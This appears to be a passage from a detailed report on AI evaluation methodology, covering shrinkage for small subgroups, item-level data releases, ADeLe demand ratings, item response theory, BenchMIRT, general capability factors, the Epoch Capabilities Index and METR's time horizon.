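Medical researchers face the same difficulties when they ask whether a drug works better for some patients than for others. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) warns of imprecise estimates, multiple tests and a tendency to read too much into extreme results. A common precaution is to choose a limited number of subgroups, perhaps 10 to 30, before seeing the data. A benchmark designer can likewise label items by skill and difficulty in advance, write enough items for each group and report every group's result with its margin of error.

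Groups planned in advance won't cover failures that nobody expected. Researchers can search the results for unusual clusters of errors, but they should treat any they find as hypotheses and test them on new items. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) proposes an easier screen, which compares each apparent pattern of failure with artificial patterns that arise by chance. The screen lacks the formal guarantees of standard corrections for multiple tests, but those corrections can be severe. When Turkel and colleagues compared all 78 pairs of their models, 34 pairs differed significantly before correction and only 15 did afterward.

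Statisticians can also improve an estimate for a small group by borrowing information from other groups, a technique called shrinkage. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, combine a group's own score, z, with the score m that the other groups would lead one to expect:

estimate = γz + (1 − γ)m, where γ = σ² / (σ² + d).

Here d is the sampling variance of the group's own score, and σ² is the variance of groups' true scores around their expected values. Suppose a model scores 30% on 20 planning items, its results on similar skills lead us to expect 60%, and true scores typically differ from expected scores by 10 points. Then γ is about 0.49 and the estimate is 45%. With 80 items, γ rises to 0.79 and the estimate is 36%, because the group's own score is more reliable.

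Kawano and colleagues tested their method on a benchmark and a set of human-graded conversations. They knew every result in both, so they could draw small samples and check the estimates against the true scores. Shrinkage made the estimates more accurate, and the 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time.

But if the model's true planning score is 30%, shrinkage has hidden some of a serious weakness, and finding such weaknesses is a main reason to split the results. The risk is greatest in the smallest groups, where the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that groups are alike. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), on school assessments, describes a simulation in which heavy shrinkage seemed accurate for groups of three or fewer students, largely because the simulation had placed those groups' true scores near the overall average. Publishing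 the raw score and the number of items next to the adjusted estimate lets readers see how much the adjustment changed the score.

When grading is the main expense, a model judge can supply some of the missing information. The judge grades every item, people grade a random sample, and the researchers use the sample to correct the judge's average. If the judge's average is 70% and its grades in the sample average 5 points higher than people's, the corrected estimate is 65%. Kawano and colleagues apply this correction within each group before shrinking the results.

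All of this depends on choosing the sample properly. Companies often have people review conversations that drew complaints, which are not typical. To measure the effect, Kawano and colleagues sampled from conversations in which users had rated every response, choosing rejected responses about twice as often as the others. As the sample grew, the margins of error shrank but the bias did not, so the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

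### Releasing item-level data

If developers release the result for every item, readers can choose their own weights and groups. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing the questions, test conditions, responses and scores in a common format should be normal practice. Its research team built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items. Methods such as ADeLe and BenchMIRT, which estimate separate capabilities, also need item-level results.

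Researchers have already used the archive to find problems that averages could not reveal. One of the bAbI tests is supposed to measure simple deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily fears. When the researchers grouped 1,000 items by which models got them right, the items fell into three clusters that largely matched the correct answer. One cluster contained only items whose answer was "sheep", and another contained almost only items whose answer was "wolf". Models' scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animal they tend to name.

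Item-level data can also reveal questions that weaker models answer correctly more often than stronger models do. The usual check is to correlate models' results on one item with their scores on the rest of the benchmark. On MMLU, one item had a correlation of 0.84, while others were near zero or negative, which can mean that the stored answer is wrong or the question is ambiguous. A low correlation may also mean that the item tests a skill the rest of the benchmark neglects, so someone has to read such items before removing them. If many models resembled A and B in the earlier example, planning items would correlate negatively with a total made up mostly of recall, and deleting them automatically would remove the only evidence about planning.

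The main objection to publishing test items is that their content can get into training data, and models may then remember the answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers can filter out test items more easily once they know them, and that outsiders can use the responses to investigate suspected leaks. The paper would also allow benchmark owners to keep some items secret, verify who gets access or delay release for a fixed period. Keeping items secret is a stronger protection than filtering, because filtering depends on the developer's honesty.

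Angulo and colleagues identify five ways in which a model can gain an unfair advantage. A private test set prevents only the first, exposure to the items themselves. A model may still have seen the questions' source documents, later reports of the outcome it has to predict, or many problems built on the same template. An agent may also find the answers during the test.

Turkel and colleagues looked for signs of leakage in their own benchmark. The solutions to 38 of its 84 main tasks are public, and the solutions to the other 46 are not. If models were learning the published solutions, newer models should have improved more on those 38 tasks. Across four families of models, the average difference in improvement between the two sets of tasks was −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to +5.0. This result shows no sign of a large effect, but the interval doesn't rule out a leak worth several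 points, and the test can't detect leaks that helped older and newer models equally.

Releasing data also takes work. Evaluators don't need to run the models again, since they already have the responses, but they have to convert and check the files, and someone has to maintain the archive. Benchmark owners who can't risk publishing their questions could still release each model's score on every item, with labels for skill and difficulty. Readers could then apply their own weights and calculate margins of error for each group, though they couldn't check whether the questions were sound.

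## Building a profile of capabilities

Average scores for different skills aren't necessarily comparable. A model that scores 70% on logic and 50% on social reasoning may have faced easier logic items. A capability profile can, in principle, avoid this problem by placing each ability on a scale that also describes how demanding the items are. Researchers can define the capabilities beforehand and rate how much of each one an item requires, or use statistics to find the capabilities that best explain which models answered which items correctly.

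### Rating what each item demands

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) defines the capabilities beforehand. Its method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates every item on 18 scales. Eleven of them cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding what other people think, and five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences.

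The last two scales cover features that make an item harder without requiring another ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books or online, and volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete it. An item with ten simple additions, all of which must be right, has more volume than an item with one, but it requires no more skill with numbers. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

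Each of the 18 scales has a rubric with levels from 0 to 5 or above and three sample items per level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l − 1) can solve an item at level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. Zhou and colleagues treat a 4 in logic as comparable to a 4 in natural science because of this rule. They based it on education statistics and judgment, and have not yet calibrated the levels by testing people.

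The same item can be at very different levels on different scales. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker has to realize that Sally will look in the basket. This item might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. To check them, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 items, with three people rating each item and then discussing it to reach a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers generally consider 0.7 good. Before discussion, the human raters' agreement with one another averaged 0.83. People who hadn't worked on the project might apply the rubrics less consistently.

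### From ratings to an ability score

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues look at its success rate on items at each level of that scale. They include an item only if it is rated no higher on any other scale, because otherwise the model might fail for an unrelated reason. For example, a question about population in the paper's supplement is rated 2 for identifying relevant information, 1 on nine other scales and 0 on the remaining eight. It therefore counts only toward the score for identifying relevant information, at level 2.

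They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates. The ability score is the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success, so a model with a score of 4 should solve about half of the items at level 4, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

Unlike an average, this score doesn't depend on how many hard items the benchmark contains. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant items correctly. If the designers had repeated the 699 hardest items 500 times, the model's average would have fallen below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability score, would have stayed the same.

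Comparing a model's abilities with an item's demands gives a prediction. The supplement suggests a simple formula for a single scale, where a is the model's ability and d the item's demand:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d))).

The table applies this formula to a typical GSM8K word problem and DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model trained to reason before answering.

| Scale | Model's ability | Item's demand | Chance of success |
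|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2 | 92% |
| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 1 | 96% |
| Learning and abstraction | 4.2 | 0 | 99% |

The item's other demands are low, so the profile predicts that the model will probably solve it. The model scored 90.5% on GSM8K. Items in the hard section of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. For a quantitative demand of 5, the formula gives this model a 38% chance of success, and an item may have several such demands. The model solved 13.3% of the problems in the hard section.

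Profiles can also explain results that look contradictory. The same model scored 59.1% on the GPQA science questions and 61.8% on the easier section of OlymMATH, even though GPQA requires less reasoning. Its GPQA score was lower because GPQA requires much more knowledge of natural and applied sciences.

In a 2025 preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 15 models and found that knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. The researchers urge caution about the score for understanding other minds, because only about 300 items contributed to it.

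### An audit of existing benchmarks

The ratings also make it possible to check construct validity without running any models. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark *sensitive* to an ability if its items have an average demand of at least 2 on that ability's scale, with a standard deviation of at least 1 so that they cover a range of levels. A benchmark is *specific* if its average demand stays below 2 on every scale it doesn't claim to measure. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. Four of them illustrate the mismatch between what a benchmark claims to measure and what its items demand.

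| Benchmark | What it claims to measure | What it was sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention and scanning |
| SAT | Critical thinking, problem-solving and analytical skills | Atypicality |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention and identifying relevant information |

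In an essay urging other researchers to adopt the method, the ADeLe Team compared the scales a benchmark was claimed to measure with the scales it was sensitive to. For each of the 14 benchmarks that were sensitive to at least one scale, the team calculated the overlap by dividing the number of scales on both lists by the number on at least one. The highest overlap was 40%, for a set of science problems called SciBench, and nine of the 14 benchmarks had none.

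These results depend on the cutoffs. A benchmark containing only very hard logic problems would fail the sensitivity test because its demands vary too little, even though it tests logic. It would still measure a weaker model's logical ability poorly. Many real tasks require both knowledge and reasoning, so low specificity is a problem mainly when someone presents the score as a measure of one ability, as developers do when they cite a coding benchmark as evidence of reasoning.

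### Predicting results on unseen tasks

To test whether the ratings predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models. Each predictor used a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to estimate from an item's 19 ratings the probability that the model would answer correctly. They compared these predictors with two methods that work from the item's wording. One fine-tuned a language model to make the prediction, and the other based it on the average of numerical codes for the item's words.

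The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen item that the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen item that it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1. The averages in the table give more weight to models with higher accuracy.

| Items to predict | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word codes |
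|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Items from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they did better on unfamiliar ones. The success rates they predicted were also close to the actual rates, differing by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on unseen benchmarks.

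Microsoft says in *ADeLe*, its announcement of the work, that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest match in the paper is GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which is not an accuracy. GPT-4o answered 71.3% of the items correctly, so predicting success every time would give 71.3% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.5. The 0.882 is also for new items from familiar tasks. In the preprint, GPT-4o's AUROC is 0.851 on unseen tasks and 0.826 on unseen benchmarks.

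Prediction was weaker for OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, as is now standard. Its AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on unseen benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this drop to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the strongest models.

Good predictions also don't show that models have 18 separate abilities. In the supplement, six of the 19 ratings predicted about as well as the full set, with average AUROCs of 0.838 on familiar tasks and 0.812 on unseen ones. Atypicality, volume and unguessability, which aren't abilities, reached 0.742 on familiar tasks by themselves. Zhou and colleagues argue for keeping all the scales because the most useful ones differed between model families, and a scale that adds little today may matter for later systems.

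All 15 models are old, and the most accurate, o1, dates from December 2024. Microsoft also mentions that GPT-5 shows gains in reasoning, but current models may be too capable for the scales to measure. Even in the original study, the best models solved many level 5 items, and some of their ability scores are above 5. Those scores are extrapolated from a curve that Zhou and colleagues forced to reach zero success at level 20. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, so locating its 50% point in mathematics would probably require much harder items. The preprint proposes a second rubric for levels 5 to 10, and the ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help develop new versions.

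### Other predefined profiles

The ADeLe Team also discusses three other frameworks that start from a list of capabilities. One is the AI capability indicators published in June 2025 by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. Experts assign each model's levels instead of deriving them from experimental results. The ADeLe Team considers this less robust than using models' results, but simpler and potentially useful to policymakers. An expert can also consider abilities that no benchmark covers, though another expert might assign a different level.

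Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI (artificial general intelligence) using categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, the leading account of human cognitive abilities, and combine the scores into a single percentage. The percentage is easy to communicate, but like any average, it can hide differences between the categories.

Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, from March 2026, uses another theoretical taxonomy, which the ADeLe Team considers better grounded than the one from Hendrycks and colleagues. The team argues that neither framework can predict performance well because neither puts tasks and models on common scales. However, the team has a competing approach, and its essay bases this criticism on the frameworks' design and reports no test of their predictions.

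### Finding capabilities in the results

Item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, needs no ratings of what an item demands. It starts with a table of right and wrong answers and estimates the models' abilities and the items' properties together. In a common version, which *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

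1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − δ))).

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the item's difficulty and α is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73% for an item with α = 1 and 95% for one with α = 3. A computer searches for the values that make the observed answers most probable. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can add a minimum chance of success to allow for guessing.

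These estimates help designers choose items that distinguish between the models being tested. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) selects items dynamically to suit each model. On MMLU, it produced more valid and less variable results than random sampling while using fifty times fewer items.

A single ability often can't explain the whole table, because one model may be better at mathematics and another at declining harmful requests. Multidimensional item response theory gives each model several abilities and each item a separate weight for each of them. With two abilities, the chance of a correct answer becomes

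1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ − δ))).

Suppose an item's weights are 0.2 for safety and 1.5 for reasoning, and a model has a 50% chance of getting it right. One more unit of safety would raise that chance to 55%, while one more unit of reasoning would raise it to 82%. The item is therefore mostly a test of reasoning, whatever its designer intended. The formula also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. That suits an item that a model can solve with either ability, but not one that requires both.

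*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses a related approach, estimating one overall trait along with a separate ability for each subject. The estimate for each subject draws on data from the others, much as estimates for small groups do under shrinkage. On data from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, this approach produced more reliable rankings than the methods it was compared with.

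### What BenchMIRT found

*BenchMIRT*, released by the research institute Ai2 in September 2026, applies the multidimensional version to 100 models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten come from a collection of safety tests, but Ai2 didn't give the software these categories. The analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated it.

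Most benchmarks tracked the dimension their designers intended, but BBQ, the test of social bias, mostly tracked reasoning. One BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, tests for age stereotypes, but a model also has to keep track of who is who and rely on the evidence in the text. A low score may therefore reflect poor comprehension as well as bias. Desai and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared model rankings.

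Scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, also tracked reasoning more closely than safety, but models with stronger reasoning tended to score lower. This is because Ai2 counts it as a success when a model refuses or fails to provide the knowledge. Averaging WMDP with the other safety tests could therefore make a model seem cautious when it only lacks the knowledge.

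Some benchmarks also mix different kinds of question. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Most of its questions tracked safety, but those about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, did so much less. In WildJailbreak, harmful prompts tracked safety, while harmless prompts that check for excessive refusals were closer to reasoning. Separate scores for each kind of question would be easier to interpret, though Ai2 doesn't conclude that these benchmarks are necessarily flawed.

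### Scales that shift with the models

BenchMIRT's two dimensions partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. Ai2 supplied tests of safety and reasoning, so the analysis had little chance of finding a separate dimension for, say, spatial reasoning. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, analyzed 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and found three main dimensions within safety: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Both studies can be accurate summaries of their different data, but neither shows how many capabilities models have.

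The results also depend on which models are tested because, as the ADeLe Team points out, statistics can reveal an ability only if models differ in it. An ability that every leading model has, such as following written instructions, would therefore not appear as a separate dimension, and neither would one that every model lacks, until some models acquired it. Earlier studies using related methods, such as factor analysis, found one to three dimensions, and the ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement mainly to changing models and narrow sets of benchmarks.

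The numbers on the scale are also relative. Adding 10 to every model's ability and every item's difficulty would leave the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the answers don't determine where zero is. When researchers add new models and refit everything, old models' scores can change. They can keep the scale steady by fixing the item values and estimating only the new model's ability, but this works only while the old items still challenge new models.

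ADeLe avoids much of this problem because it calculates a model's scores from that model's results alone. The scores still depend on which model rates the items. GPT-4o's ratings had an average agreement of 0.86 with the human consensus, compared with 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for a small Llama model. According to the supplement, the scores also depend somewhat on which demands tend to occur together in the chosen items.

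Zhou and colleagues also object that most versions of item response theory can't predict success on a new item, because they need other models' answers to estimate its difficulty. Newer work weakens this objection. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) builds a multidimensional model to predict results on questions outside the original data. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* predicts results on 112 held-out tasks with an average error below 7% after a model has answered 16 items.

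### Whether human categories fit machines

Predefined scales stay the same when models change, but they may divide up abilities in ways that don't match how models work. ADeLe's levels also depend on how many people could solve an item, and a task that is hard for people, such as multiplying two 20-digit numbers mentally, can be easy for a machine.

Zhou and colleagues reply that they don't assume humans and AI systems share the same structure of abilities. They treat two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks require a high level of one but not the other. Most of the scales had low or moderate correlations with each other across the items, and only two correlations were above 0.8. This is good evidence that tasks make different demands, but it doesn't show that models have a separate ability for each, since one improvement in training could raise several scores at once.

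A more direct test is whether models fail more often as the rated demand rises. The supplement examines this for each scale, using only items on which no other demand is higher. Models succeeded less often as demand rose on every scale except spatial and physical reasoning. The human categories therefore give some information about what is difficult for models, but the spatial scale needs better items or a different definition.

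Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines 35 mathematical abilities in advance, drawing on cognitive theory and knowledge of the subject, then uses multidimensional item response theory to estimate each model's level from the models' answers. The abilities have clear meanings from the start, but researchers still have to choose the right ones, and the scores may shift when the set of models changes.

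## The case for a single capability score

A capability profile is worth the extra work only if models have noticeably different strengths. If a model that is better at mathematics is nearly always better at law, biology and programming too, a single score holds most of the information in eighteen separate ones. ADeLe's own results give this view some support, since six of its 19 ratings predicted success about as well as the full set.

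A single score also lets researchers compare models released years apart, even if the benchmarks that the older ones took have since saturated. Developers have fewer results to choose from when they advertise a model, and flaws in any one benchmark matter less. Suppose each benchmark score consists of a part that all benchmarks share and a part of its own, and any two benchmarks have a correlation of r. In an average of k benchmarks, the shared part accounts for a fraction

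r / (r + (1 − r)/k)

of the variation between models. With r = 0.68, this is 68% for one benchmark and about 96% for an average of ten. Leaked questions, wrong stored answers and lucky runs mostly cancel out, provided they don't affect all ten benchmarks in the same way.

### How researchers look for a general factor

Researchers start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns to have the same average and spread. *Principal component analysis* then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation. If the first component accounts for 80% of the variance, a single number per model can reproduce 80% of the variation in the table.

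If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If every pair of 12 benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first principal component accounts for 8% of the variance in standardized scores when r = 0, 54% when r = 0.5 and 82% when r = 0.8. A large first component therefore shows that the benchmarks are strongly correlated, but doesn't explain why.

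*Factor analysis* treats each score as the result of one or more unobserved factors plus a remainder specific to that benchmark. It models only the variation that benchmarks share, whereas principal component analysis also includes the variation specific to each one. A *general factor* is a single factor that raises scores on every benchmark. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often generate random tables the same size as the table of scores and keep only the factors that are larger than those found in the random tables.

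The idea of a single capability score comes from psychology. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that the first component of human test scores typically accounts for 40–60% of their variance. Psychologists still disagree about whether this reflects one underlying ability or many overlapping ones, and statistics alone can't settle the question for AI models either.

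### Evidence that one factor dominates

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If coding and mathematics were largely separate abilities, the second figure should be much lower than the first. However, some comparisons used as few as five models.

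Larger samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. Its main analysis covered 96 configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and no other component was larger than chance would produce.

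Zhu also examined whether four benchmarks of professional or agent work, including GDPval, measure something that the other eight don't. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and applied two tests. The structural test required the four benchmarks to form a separate factor after adjusting for models' release dates, but they did not.

In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. The average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden professional and agent scores. The three factors explained 80.8%, which left about a sixth less of the variation unexplained. The three factors did better than the average with the linear methods that predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

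The two tests give different results because a factor has to be fairly large to stand out from chance in a sample of 96, while even a small pattern can improve a prediction. The result shows that one number captures most of the differences between models but misses some real ones. It doesn't show that professional work is a distinct ability, because the three factors also did better on seven of the eight other benchmarks. Zhu recommends that anyone who claims a benchmark measures something new run both tests and report which one the benchmark passed.

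### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to be a single score that remains useful for years. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so a plain average would unfairly favor models that took mostly easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

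The index solves this by using models that took several of the same tests. If models that score 90% on an old benchmark score only 20% on a new one, the new one must be harder. A model that has taken only the new benchmark can then go on the same scale as one that has taken only the old one. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index applies the formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

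expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI estimates all the values together from the scores alone, without using release dates or training compute. It then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show the effect of the slope. The first two rows below come from Epoch AI, and the last two apply the formula to higher scores.

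| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

Epoch AI's capability index needs harder benchmarks as models improve, because ARC-AGI works well for separating models that score around 145 on the index but can hardly distinguish 169 from 174. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later. The leading score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead represents about four months of progress.

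Researchers can also use a long record on one scale to look for changes in the pace of progress. Most individual benchmarks would saturate too soon to provide such a record. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models' rate of improvement nearly doubled around April 2024. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. The method is therefore better for deciding when to investigate than for proving that progress has accelerated.

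As with other scales fitted to models' results, a score is informative only when compared with other models' scores, and new data can shift old scores slightly. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very capable in its field.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where nobody has a usable time, experts estimate one. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task:

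chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours if β is 1, but only half an hour if β is 0.5.

The ECI and the time horizon agree well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. Two measures built in different ways would be unlikely to match so closely if each mostly reflected its own choice of tasks, although both also rise with a model's release date, which could explain some of the agreement.

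The original tasks are now too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. In an analysis of its method, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and found that results for these models increasingly depended on technical choices. When it replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

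In METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

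The trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

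Multiplying the time a task takes people by a fixed factor doesn't raise its difficulty by a fixed amount either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean capability is growing at a steady rate.

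### Why the correlations may exaggerate

Most of these studies cover models released over several years, and newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose a score is the sum of general capability and a skill specific to the benchmark. If general capability has a standard deviation of 20 points and each specific skill has one of 10, two benchmarks will correlate at 20²/(20² + 10²), or 0.80. Among models released in the same few months, general capability might have a standard deviation of only 5 points, which would lower the correlation to 5²/(5² + 10²), or 0.20.

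Epoch AI warns that its correlation data for METR's time horizon covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and that models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

When Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the first factor explained 59.6% of the variance the benchmarks share, down from 74.5%. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true drop could be zero or more than 30 points. Krakauer grouped models by release period and analyzed four benchmarks within each group. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group had only four models, so this is only weak evidence of growing specialization.

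Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for model size. A statistical model that separated size from capabilities predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than one based on principal components.

These adjustments show that a general factor that explains six years of progress well may explain much less of the difference between this month's models. They don't show that the factor is an illusion. Newer and larger models are better partly because their developers have made real improvements, as Zhu points out, and removing the effect of release date removes those improvements too.

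Benchmarks can also correlate because they test much the same things. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their 75% factor as a sign of redundancy. They gave ten models tests adapted from neuropsychology, and scores on visual pattern puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.68, but the result suggests that a wider range of tests might weaken the general factor.

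Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, looked for overlap between individual questions, using results for more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six possible structures and preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the benchmark. The general factor was strong and closely related to model size. But even after they accounted for these factors, answers to some questions remained correlated, including questions from different benchmarks. Many of the models are variants of the same few originals, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

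Factor analysis, like the other statistical methods for building profiles, also misses any skill that all models have or all lack. In a likely example from METR's update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The missing skill could matter greatly to someone who wants to automate research.

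### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after removing the general component, which accounted for about half of the variance in the data behind the ECI. The second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it did well at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. GPT-5 scored lowest, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

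Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics.

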